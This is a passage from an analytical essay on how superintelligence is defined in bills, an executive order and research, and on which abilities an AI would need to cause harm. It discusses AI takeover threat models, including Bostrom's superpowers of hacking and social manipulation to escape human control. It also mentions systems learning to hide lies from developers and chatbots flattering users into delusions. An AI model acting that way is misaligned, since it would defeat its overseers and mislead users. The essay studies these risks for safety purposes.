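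These definitions also differ in whom they compare the machine with. In the same press release, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio says that AI could surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks" within a few years. Such a system could still lose to a specialist at every task, because most individuals are not specialists in any given subject. Google DeepMind defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually thought of as the stage before superintelligence, as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Hardin's definition of superintelligence also uses "most", but it requires the system to beat all humans rather than just match them.

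### Two bills and an executive order

In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that would make developers of very large AI systems take part in a government testing program. To be an "artificial superintelligence" under the bill, a system needs three traits:

1. It can work autonomously for long periods, in open-ended environments and toward broad objectives.
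2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks".
3. It could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

The third trait makes danger part of the definition. A system that outperformed everyone at everything but couldn't alter itself would not qualify as superintelligent. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the Statement, similarly said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control, although outperforming people at cognitive tasks doesn't logically imply that. If superintelligence is defined as uncontrollable, the definition assumes an answer to whether people could control it before anyone has looked at the evidence.

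A year later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Their bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports the first test as surpassing people "across most fields". This is stricter than the sponsors' wording, since a broad range need not be a majority and matching is easier than surpassing.

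Trump's executive order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents. According to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term for now means what "artificial intelligence" already means in federal law. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* explains that the law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. A spam filter qualifies because it predicts which messages are unwanted, and the definition doesn't require any comparison with human ability. The same article says that in the AI field superintelligence means surpassing people "across every single domain", which is a much stricter definition.

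### One system, different verdicts

Suppose everyone accepts the same list of 100 cognitive tasks, and a company has two versions of an AI system. The early version is far better than any human at 60 tasks, which cover the sciences, mathematics and engineering, and as good as a typical adult at 39 others. It can't do the last task, reading a clock with hands, which most ten-year-olds can do. The later version is far better than any human at 99 tasks but still can't read the clock.

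| Source | How much superiority it requires | Early version (far ahead on 60) | Later version (far ahead on 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | All intellectual activities | No | No |
| Bostrom | Virtually all domains of interest | No | Yes |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Essentially all tasks | No | Yes |
| Hardin | Most tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Most domains or tasks (matching is enough), plus autonomy and the potential to modify itself | Only if it has the other two traits | Only if it has the other two traits |
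| Sanders and Casar | A broad range (matching is enough), or the ability to disempower humanity | Yes | Yes |
| Executive order | None | Yes | Yes |

Only Good's definition excludes a machine for being unable to tell the time, even if it has overtaken every scientist, mathematician and engineer in the world. The early version counts as superintelligent under either the Statement's definition or its press release's, but not both.

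These verdicts depend on the list of tasks as well as the definition. If the testers merged the 60 scientific tasks into 20 broader ones, the list would shrink to 60 tasks and the early version would lead on only a third of them. It would then fail Hardin's definition, even though its abilities had not changed. There is no official list, and there seems to be no correct answer to whether organic and inorganic chemistry are one task or two. A definition that requires superiority at "most" tasks therefore leaves much of the decision to whoever writes the list.

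### How often one system wins everything

Good's definition is close to dominance, but it also requires the machine to be far ahead on every dimension. The earlier coin-toss example showed that dominance is rare between evenly matched agents. It is surprisingly rare even when one agent is much stronger. Suppose a machine has an independent 95 percent chance of beating people on each ability. The chance that it wins on all n abilities is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 36 percent for 20 abilities and about 0.6 percent for 100. In nearly all the remaining cases neither side dominates, because people would have to win on every ability to dominate the machine. To have an even chance of winning on all 100, the machine would need about a 99.3 percent chance on each.

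If the definition allows a few exceptions, the same machine is much more likely to meet it. It has a 62 percent chance of surpassing humans at 95 or more of the 100 abilities, and a 99 percent chance of surpassing them at 90 or more. Changing the requirement from "all" to "at least nine in ten" therefore turns an almost certain failure into an almost certain pass.

### Weighted totals

To rank every pair of agents, we can give each ability a weight and add up the results. An agent with abilities a₁ to aₙ then gets the total w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ, where the weights wᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Two totals can always be compared, but the weights may decide which is larger. Suppose a machine and a person have these scores out of 100:

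| Ability | Machine | Person | Weights chosen by a laboratory | Weights chosen by a nursing home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific reasoning | 95 | 60 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Programming | 90 | 50 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reading other people's moods | 40 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Handling unfamiliar practical problems | 45 | 85 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With the laboratory's weights, the machine scores 38 + 27 + 8 + 4.5 = 77.5 and the person scores 24 + 15 + 16 + 8.5 = 63.5. With the nursing home's weights, the machine scores 9.5 + 18 + 12 + 18 = 57.5 and the person scores 6 + 10 + 24 + 34 = 74. The ranking reverses because the employers give the abilities different weights, and each has good reasons for caring more about some abilities than others.

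Equal weights are no more neutral. They give the machine 67.5 and the person 68.75, but this result depends on counting ten points of programming the same as ten points of reading moods. If we scored programming by the number of working programs written in a day, the machine might get 5,000 and the person 2, and the machine would win easily with the same weights.

One agent dominates another exactly when it has the higher total under every possible set of positive weights. If it is behind on even one ability, someone can make it lose by putting nearly all the weight on that ability. Dominance therefore requires winning even under unreasonable weightings, such as those that count almost nothing except clocks. A sensible middle course is to require a win only under weightings that a reasonable person might use. The early version of the imagined system would fail this test, because it might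 lose under the nursing home's reasonable weighting. The later version would probably pass.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to choose the weights without relying on anybody's interests. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it with the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

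- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
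- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

The formula is a weighted total over environments instead of abilities, and each environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)). Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter justified this by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. An agent that learns well should do well in simple environments before it does well in complicated ones.

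The formula doesn't refer to humans or brains, so it applies to any agent. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on how alien the minds of language models may be, cites it as a definition meant for systems that may differ substantially from people. The paper points out that under definitions of this kind, a system can be radically non-human and still comparable with us in reasoning, planning or learning.

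Nobody can use the formula directly, because no program can work out K(μ) for every environment. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, because the length of the shortest program does. Suppose a maze takes 10 bits and a card game 20 in one language. The maze then counts 1,024 times as much as the card game. If the lengths are swapped in another language, the card game counts 1,024 times as much as the maze. Mathematicians can prove that switching languages changes the lengths by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a change of only 10 bits in each length is enough to cause this reversal.

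In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that the measure is "entirely subjective", in that a perverse enough choice of language can give a foolish agent a high score or a brilliant one a low score. They also proved that no agent dominates any other across all the environments in E, because for any agent, however foolish, some environment rewards exactly the moves it would make and punishes every other move. A definition that requires superiority at every task is therefore impossible to satisfy if the list of tasks is complete enough.

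Perverse languages and environments matter little in practice because nobody would choose them. The weights' preference for simplicity is a more practical limitation, since simplicity has little to do with what people care about or fear. Running a hospital takes far more bits to describe than noughts and crosses, so the formula gives it almost no weight, and the same must be true of designing a virus.

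### Abilities that rise together

The calculations with 0.95ⁿ assume that abilities are independent, but in people they are correlated. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and even at telling musical notes apart. Researchers have since found the same pattern in hundreds of data sets. They summarize it with a *general factor*, a single quantity that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different mental tests. In a varied set of tests, it typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences in people's scores.

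In the simplest version of the idea, each person has a level g of the general factor. The person's score on test i is λᵢg plus a part specific to that test, where λᵢ measures how strongly the test depends on g. If g and the scores are standardized, the correlation between tests i and j is λᵢλⱼ. With λ = 0.7 on every test, any two tests correlate at about 0.5, and g accounts for about half of the variation on each. The other half leaves enough room for someone to be good at geometry and bad at French.

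AI models show a similar pattern. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, specialized knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The scores were positively correlated, and a general factor fitted them well. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects something like intelligence or only how much a model has learned. Many publicly available models are also modified copies of a few originals, so the sample contains fewer than 591 independent cases.

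Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one Capabilities Index. Epoch assumes that each model has a single capability level and each benchmark a single difficulty level, and that a model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability minus difficulty increases, with a score of half when the two are equal. This works well enough to compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmarks. But the method would produce one number per model even if one number described the models poorly, so the index is evidence for a general factor only to the extent that it predicts scores accurately. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch reported a second pattern in the scores, which he called "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models tended to be better at tasks with many steps and tools, and worse at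 vision and mathematics, than their general level would suggest.

Correlations between abilities make dominance more likely. Suppose again that the machine has a 95 percent chance of beating people on each ability, but that the sizes of its leads follow a bell curve and any two of them correlate at 0.5. Its chance of winning all 20 abilities rises from 36 percent to about 66 percent, and of winning all 100 from 0.6 percent to about 44 percent. Kelly treats a mind as a bundle of unrelated abilities, which makes dominance look far rarer than it need be. With 100 abilities, though, people still win at least one more often than not, even at this level of correlation.

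Kelly could also object that these correlations compare people with people, or AI models with AI models. Among cars, engine power, top speed and price tend to rise together, and the same is true of boats, but this doesn't tell us how to compare a car with a boat. Each group may have its own general factor, made up of different abilities in different proportions. The correlations among models do suggest that a better model will usually be better at most things, including the subjects where earlier models were weak. But if models start far behind people in one of those subjects, they can improve for years and still be behind.

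An IQ test also cannot put a model and a person on the same scale, according to Chilson and Schwitzgebel. Its puzzles are useful for testing humans because people who solve them tend to be good at other things too. A language model that solves the same puzzles may not be. Some models already score above the human average, but nobody concludes that they can do everything a person with that score can do.

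### "Strange intelligence"

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* is a careful recent defense of the view that intelligence doesn't fit on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject what they call the linear model, in which AI climbs from narrow systems such as chess programs to human-level AGI, and then to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general when the range of goals and environments is broader. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think there is a non-arbitrary way to list the goals and environments or weigh them against each other.

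Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone who tries to measure intelligence with a single number. This person divides cognition into types of task, weights them, measures a system's performance on each, and combines the results into a score such as 3.56, perhaps with a heavy penalty for incompetence at anything important. They say someone else could always build an equally plausible model that gives a very different score.

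They also criticize using humans as the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. People can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and it would be unfair to judge our intelligence by how poorly we echolocate compared with dolphins. The paper proposes replacing "narrow" and "general" intelligence with "familiar" and "strange" intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and an AI system's is the strangest people have yet encountered.

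Their example is image recognition. Researchers can change a picture so slightly that no human would notice, and a program that labeled it correctly before will confidently mislabel it. A 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that such programs respond consistently to real patterns that people can't see in the images. On this view, the program recognizes things in a different way from people and has different blind spots, whereas some critics conclude from its mistakes that it never understood anything.

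The paper builds on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who classes chatbots as "savant systems", meaning systems that are far above humans at some things and well below them at others. To match a normal human on ordinary tasks, chatbots would have to improve in some ways and become worse in others, and developers have little reason to make them worse. Schneider therefore warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent could be caught off guard. This seems the most useful point in the discussion for anyone worried about danger, because there may be no humanlike stage to serve as a warning.

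The argument against the linear model is convincing about exact scores, but less so where the authors deny that any score reflects something real. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner's claim that different intellectual skills are poorly correlated in humans, but the general factor, which reflects positive correlations among such skills, is one of the best-replicated findings in psychology. Their case is stronger for comparisons between people and machines, because a factor found among people need not apply to machines.

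Arbitrary weights are also less of a problem than the 3.56 example suggests, because two plausible models may produce different numbers but the same ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this when they say that chess programs are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". We could likewise call the later version of the imagined system smarter than humans, since it is ahead of them by almost any plausible metric of ability.

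### Rules that use the word

A system can fail a strict definition of superintelligence and still be dangerous. The early version of the imagined system fails Good's definition, Bostrom's and the Statement's, although it is far better than any human at biology, chemistry and engineering. If it were willing to help someone make a weapon, or had aims of its own that required one, its trouble with clocks would not make anyone safer. Other weaknesses might matter more, depending on which abilities a particular harm requires, but counting tasks does not show which ones.

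A ban with a strict definition would also be easy to evade. If the law prohibited only systems that beat people at everything, a developer could comply by leaving clocks out of the training data. Both bills address this by covering systems that someone could "easily" modify to meet the definition. That provision handles deliberate gaps, but it would not cover a system with a weakness that nobody knows how to fix.

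A loose definition can cover too much. General-purpose chatbots arguably already match a typical adult across a broad range of tasks, so the first test in the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar might cover products that millions of people use. If "human performance" means the performance of the best humans, the test covers much less. Under the bill, a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence, and people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Developers therefore need to know in advance whether the ban covers their systems.

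The bill from Hawley and Blumenthal avoids most of this trouble because hardly anything in it depends on the term "artificial superintelligence". It requires developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to take part in testing or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The term appears only where the bill tells officials to assess how close AI is to superintelligence and to prepare options for dealing with it, and its vagueness does little harm there. The Standard reports that the House version of the ban also uses a computing threshold for a separate pause on advanced AI, set ten times lower at 10²⁵ operations. A company can count operations before it starts training but can measure abilities only afterwards. However, the count doesn't measure ability, so a dangerous system might stay below the threshold as training methods improve.

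The second test that Sanders and Casar propose, the ability to disempower humanity, comes closest to what people fear, and it doesn't require comparing human and machine abilities. Nobody can safely try it out, so testers would have to look for the separate abilities that disempowering humanity would require. The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on the day of the executive order works more like this, although its title includes "Super Intelligence". According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies promise controls on their models in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and controls to stop the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The accord is voluntary, but a law could name the same dangers and set a limit for each without requiring anyone to decide whether a system is smarter than a person.

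Laws that do use the word will need to define it themselves, because its official meaning may soon change again. The executive order gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" and to consider whether it should replace the definition of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says the order changes no statute and only Congress can adopt the new definition, but adopting it could change which products existing AI laws cover. If Congress chose a definition that required superhuman ability, laws that now cover a program that sorts job applications might no longer apply to it, even though the program can treat people unfairly without being better than them at anything.

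## Working out which abilities a danger requires, and when one weakness prevents it

To judge how dangerous an AI system is, asking whether it is good enough to do a particular kind of harm is more useful than asking whether it is "better than humans". Arguments about the second question get stuck on which tasks to count and how to weigh them. A drunk driver drives worse than almost everyone he might hit, but he can still harm them because that only requires starting the car and getting it onto the road.

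### Two lists of dangerous abilities

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
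- *Agentic planning*: it makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: its model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. It could work out, for example, what would happen if someone tried to switch it off.

A system can easily have one of these abilities without the others. Carlsmith says that AlphaGo plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request shows agentic planning only if it wrote the plan to advance an objective of its own.

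The table sets Bostrom's superpowers, with the uses that the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8* gives for them, beside the nearest tasks under advanced capability.

| Superpower | What an AI would use it for | Nearest task under advanced capability |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | None |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals against opposition | Business, military and political strategy |
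| Social manipulation | Getting support and escaping human control | Persuasion and manipulation |
| Hacking | Stealing money and hardware, escaping control | Hacking |
| Technology research | Creating military force or surveillance | Scientific research and engineering |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on a takeover | None, though business strategy is close |

Carlsmith drew on Bostrom's list of superpowers when he described how an AI might gain power, so the overlap is not independent confirmation. Intelligence amplification is missing from his tasks because his argument doesn't assume that an AI will improve itself.

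The two writers set very different standards. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, whereas Carlsmith compares the system with the best individual humans. An AI that outdid every human hacker would meet his standard, but it would have no hacking superpower if the world's security teams, with all their software, could still stop it. Carlsmith sets his standard low on purpose because he is trying to describe what a dangerous system would need, not what would be enough to make it dangerous. He doubts that any threshold of ability is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

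Carlsmith's main additions are agentic planning and strategic awareness. Without them, a system that is brilliant at engineering has no reason to seek power for itself. But only one danger requires them, that of an AI seeking power in ways nobody intended. A person who uses an AI to do harm can supply the plan and the awareness, and an accident may happen without either.

Neither list includes short-term memory or any of Kelly's other kinds of thinking. Both writers list tasks, and people and machines may do the same task with different mixtures of abilities. To find out if poor memory makes an AI safe, we have to work out whether causing the harm requires good memory.

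### The route test

Most dangers can come about by several routes, each of which requires certain abilities at certain levels. Let tᵣᵢ be the minimum level of ability i that route r requires, and let eᵢ be the agent's *effective* level of that ability, counting whatever tools and help it has. The route is open if eᵢ is at least tᵣᵢ for every ability it requires, and the danger is real if at least one route is open. A weakness in ability i prevents the danger by itself only if eᵢ is below tᵣᵢ on every route.

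The formula contains no human scores, though they sometimes matter indirectly. For example, the level of ability required to win a negotiation depends on who is on the other side. In other cases, such as crossing a river, the required level depends only on the task.

Humans endanger chimpanzees by hunting them, clearing their forests and infecting them with diseases. None of these requires remembering flashed numerals, so having better memories than ours would not protect the chimpanzees. Infecting them requires no ability at all, since a person with a cough can do it just by getting close enough.

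Weaknesses can also protect people in combination. A system might have only two routes to causing harm, and be too clumsy for one and too poor at persuasion for the other. Together the weaknesses block both routes, though neither would alone. This is a better argument for safety than pointing to one spectacular failure, but it is also more fragile, because an improvement in either ability would open a route.

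An AI is dangerous if even one route to causing harm is open to it, so anyone who relies on a weakness to prevent harm has to consider every route, including those nobody has thought of. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* observed that the spread of AI companions, and the delusions that some chatbots had encouraged by flattering their users, had surprised most observers. AI manipulation of elections, which many people had thought imminent, had not materialized, so forecasters had been watching the wrong routes. But we can't assume that an unknown route is always open, because then even a pocket calculator would count as dangerous. Someone who says a system is dangerous should be able to describe at least one route in general terms and show that the system has the abilities it requires.

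### Substitutes for a weak memory

Hardly anyone can multiply two six-digit numbers in their head, but most people can do it with pencil and paper. The written method breaks the problem into 36 single-digit multiplications and some additions, and never requires remembering more than a digit or two. This is *substitution*, which means making up for a weak ability with another ability, a tool, more attempts or someone else's help. Writing makes a person's effective memory much better than the memory a psychologist would measure.

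Using a tool to make up for a weak ability takes time. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares people who are quick at mental arithmetic with people who need a calculator. She guesses that the quick ones make more use of rough estimates and buy cheaper groceries, but don't make better large financial decisions, because anyone will bother to use a calculator for those. A pencil wouldn't have helped the Kyoto students against Ayumu, since nobody can write down the positions of five numerals in 210 milliseconds. So an AI's weak short-term memory could protect people from a harm that the AI has to do in a second or two, with no chance to record anything. It offers much less protection from a harm that takes months.

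Notes make up for a poor memory only if the person writes down the right things and rereads them. An AI with a poor memory and unlimited storage would likewise need some skill at deciding what to save and when to look at it.

Planning is harder to replace than memory because an agent uses planning to find its substitutes. A forgetful man, for example, buys a diary only if he notices that he forgets appointments. This is a reason to expect more safety from an AI's weak planning than from its weak memory, at least when no person is planning for it.

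An AI can also use one ability to gain another. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, a reader suggests that an AI with superhuman social skills could get human researchers to improve it, and that one with ordinary social skills and a lot of money could probably do the same. Another reader imagines a trading program that acquires a large share of the world's wealth. Someone replies that governments would close the electronic markets and make traders sign paper contracts in person rather than let this happen. The reply is fair, because money can substitute for other abilities only while people are willing to accept it.

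People may be very willing to supply what a dangerous AI lacks. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees far more intelligent than humans and keeping them in a laboratory, where they work for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, win elections for their clients and find cures for cancer. They have no money or freedom, but they would take power if they got the chance. He thinks it would be very hard not to use them in a pandemic, and each use would give them some influence outside the laboratory. These imaginary chimpanzees are more instructive here than Ayumu, because humans supply what they lack.

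### The arithmetic of weak stages

Suppose a route has five stages and an agent has an independent 90 percent chance of getting through each. Its chance of getting through all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If its chance at one stage is only 10 percent, the total falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.1, which is under 7 percent. The weak ability at that stage is a *bottleneck*, which limits the result however strong the other abilities are. If the agent became perfect at the other four stages, its total would still be only 10 percent. Doubling its chance at the weak stage to 20 percent would raise the total more, to 13 percent.

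So skeptics are right that one weakness can matter a great deal. But suppose the agent finds a tool that gets it through the weak stage half the time when its own effort fails. Its chance of passing that stage becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and its overall chance of success rises to 36 percent, even though its own ability hasn't changed.

Repeated attempts can also make up for a weakness, even one that makes each attempt very likely to fail. With a success rate of 6.56 percent, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0656)²⁰, or about 74 percent.

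Real attempts may not be independent, though, because twenty copies of one program will tend to have the same weaknesses. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the route contains an obstacle that no copy can get past, and that without such an obstacle each attempt independently has a 13.1 percent chance of succeeding. A single attempt still succeeds 6.56 percent of the time on average, but the chance of at least one success in 20 falls to 47 percent. If all 20 copies always succeed or fail together, that chance is only 6.56 percent, the same as for a single attempt.

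A failed attempt may also alert the people it threatened. If their response to each failure halves the next attempt's chance of success, the agent's chance of ever succeeding never exceeds about 13 percent, however many times it tries. The agent might also learn from its failures. If each one raises its chance at the weak stage by a percentage point, from 10 percent on the first attempt to 29 percent on the twentieth, its chance of succeeding at least once in those twenty attempts is about 94 percent.

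| What happens across 20 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| All succeed or fail together, or the first failure ends the series | 7% |
| Each failure halves the next attempt's chance | 13% |
| A hidden obstacle blocks every attempt half the time | 47% |
| Attempts are independent | 74% |
| Each failure adds a percentage point at the weak stage | 94% |

I invented these figures for illustration. Every row starts with the same weakness, and whether it protects anyone depends mostly on what happens after the first failure.

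Carlsmith calls early, containable failures "warning shots" and thinks people might well respond to them in time. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build much less nuclear power. But he gives several reasons not to count on this. Noticing a problem doesn't solve it, and a quick fix may hide it. If developers penalize a system whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to tell only lies they won't catch. More capable systems are also better at predicting which misbehavior people would detect, so failures may become rarer without the systems becoming safer. And some companies or governments may continue anyway because they expect to profit. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a consensus on climate change began to form in the 1980s, but more than 30 years later the problem was still getting worse.

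Retrying makes up for a weakness better when each attempt is cheap and hard to notice. Sending a persuasive message costs almost nothing, and few people may notice if it fails. But building a factory takes money, workers and land, so an agent couldn't try it 20 times in secret.

### The case for strong bottlenecks

The best arguments for strong bottlenecks concern things outside any ability profile, such as money, permission and time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Like Chapman, they attribute human power to tools and knowledge, not to better brains. An extremely capable AI can still have little power if nobody gives it any.

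*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, describes the disagreement as being about whether a more capable system is inevitably a more powerful one. People worried about superintelligence assume it is, so they concentrate on keeping control of the system. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that assumption and look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation. They also expect power to spread slowly. As a review in Jotwell explains, they distinguish inventing a technology from using it in products and from adopting it across society, and only invention depends mainly on engineers. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, are similarly impatient with writers who expect AI to dissolve human institutions.

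Bostrom's view can also be put as a claim about bottlenecks. In *Superintelligence*, a short answer to a magazine's annual question that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) says that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilization. If he is right, adding brain power should speed everything up, by an amount that depends on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose a research project is half thinking and half experiments. If a machine does the thinking a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over half as long as before. If thinking takes 99 percent of the time, the project goes about 91 times faster. Grace expects fields such as medicine to be nearer the first case.

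Grace gives further reasons to doubt that intelligence leads to power. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. She argues that a machine somewhat cleverer than a person should therefore be compared with one member of such a project, not with the whole project. The machine would also be competing with people who have their own AI tools. And if companies own the AI systems and keep what the systems earn, the systems won't get richer by doing their jobs well.

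She adds that intelligence does not seem to make people very powerful. Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected politicians are only slightly smarter than average. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and an AI might start with none of them.

### Limits on prediction

A planner has to predict the results of its actions, which is very hard in some systems. In a *chaotic* system, such as the weather, small errors in the initial measurements grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose the error doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown about a thousandfold. The forecast is then good for 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measurements a thousand times more precise would add only 20 days, and measurements a million times more precise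 would add 40. Intelligence can't get around this limit, because it comes from the measurements.

Sotala notes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that societies may be hard to predict for similar reasons, so even a superhuman intelligence might have only a limited advantage over people. He also reports a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which chess masters, test pilots and weather forecasters perform well, while stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and parole officers perform badly, partly because they get poor feedback on their judgments. Several of the professions that do badly involve predicting what people will do. A scheming AI would have to do the same, and it might get no better feedback.

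But Shanteau's list can support the opposite conclusion. If human experts are poor at predicting people, an AI wouldn't have to be very good at it to surpass them. In a contest, it only needs to do better than its opponent.

Sotala himself replies that the existence of limits doesn't show that humans are close to them, and he concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. Planning also doesn't always require long forecasts. A sailor can't predict each gust of wind, but gets to the harbour by adjusting the sails as the wind changes. Chaos is a much less serious obstacle when someone can revise a plan every day than when the plan has to be right from the start.

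### Replies to the case for bottlenecks

Grace's evidence about income is weaker than it seems because it compares people who can each do about one person's work, whereas a company can run many copies of a program at once. She herself thinks AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, and that enough of them together could probably overpower humanity. Carlsmith argues that chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans even though no single human institution rules the world, so many separate AI systems could leave people powerless without any one of them being in charge.

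A reader of Grace's post disputes her comparison between AI and humans with AI tools. If an AI is better than a person, he says, two AIs should be better than a person and an AI. This isn't always true, because partners with different weaknesses can cover for each other, whereas two copies of one system would make the same mistakes. His claim becomes more plausible as the person contributes less, and a person who has to read and approve every step can greatly slow a fast system.

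The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people can remove the bottleneck they describe. An AI has less power without a bank account, but somebody can open one for it in an afternoon. A policy of keeping power away from AI systems protects people only while nearly everyone follows it. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably agree, since they want institutions and regulation to maintain the policy, but they are more confident than Carlsmith that this will succeed.

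Some of the dispute is only about words. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* criticizes Bostrom for using "intelligence" in three different senses. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in many environments, as Legg and Hutter propose, then greater intelligence brings greater power more or less by definition. If it means skill at reasoning and learning, whether it brings power is an empirical question, and Grace's politicians and stockbrokers are relevant evidence. An argument can't establish that intelligence brings power in the first sense and then assume that it does in the second.

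### Evidence that would help decide

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is unusually easy to test because they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI forecasts stop improving at about the level of good human teams, that would suggest that humans are already near the limit of how well such events can be forecast, whereas further improvement would mean the limit is further away. *AI is Not Normal Technology* claims that events have already falsified these predictions or soon will. It also argues that a technology can spread gradually at first and still not be "normal", so slow adoption alone wouldn't prove Narayanan and Kapoor right.

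Success on these two tests would still not show that a system can gain power, because a good forecaster may have nobody who listens to it. A more direct test would give a system a long, harmless project and remove one thing it normally relies on, such as its notes or a particular program. If the system fails, it has a bottleneck there. If it finds another way to finish, that weakness can't be relied on for safety. Testers should repeat the project many times, because more attempts probably won't help a system that fails 20 times at the same stage, but they probably will help one whose 20 failures come at different stages.

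Testing the system alone can't tell us how defenders will behave. That evidence has to come from real incidents, which show how quickly people notice a problem, whether they fix the cause or only the symptom, and whether the same thing happens again somewhere else. Without this information, an absence of harm is ambiguous. The systems may have been too weak, the defences may have worked, or nobody may have tried to cause harm.

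The most informative evidence about power may come from ordinary workplaces. Suppose an AI is better than the specialists at some job in hospitals and banks. If, ten years later, a person with time to think still has to approve its important decisions, Narayanan and Kapoor's bottleneck still limits its power. If approval has become a formality because checking takes too long, the AI has gained power even though its abilities haven't improved.

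## Testing the argument on AI systems with uneven abilities

Kelly was right that machine minds would be uneven. In 2026 one AI model could complete a simulated attack on a company's network but could hardly play puzzle games that ordinary people solve. It is less clear whether such weaknesses protect anyone. Some disappeared within months, and people got around others by changing the software that runs the model. But a few have kept AI systems, or the people using them, from succeeding.

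### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) profiles the abilities of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its cognitive abilities. The models are scored on ten abilities, worth 10 points each, with questions that resemble those psychologists ask people. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of statistical work on human test scores.

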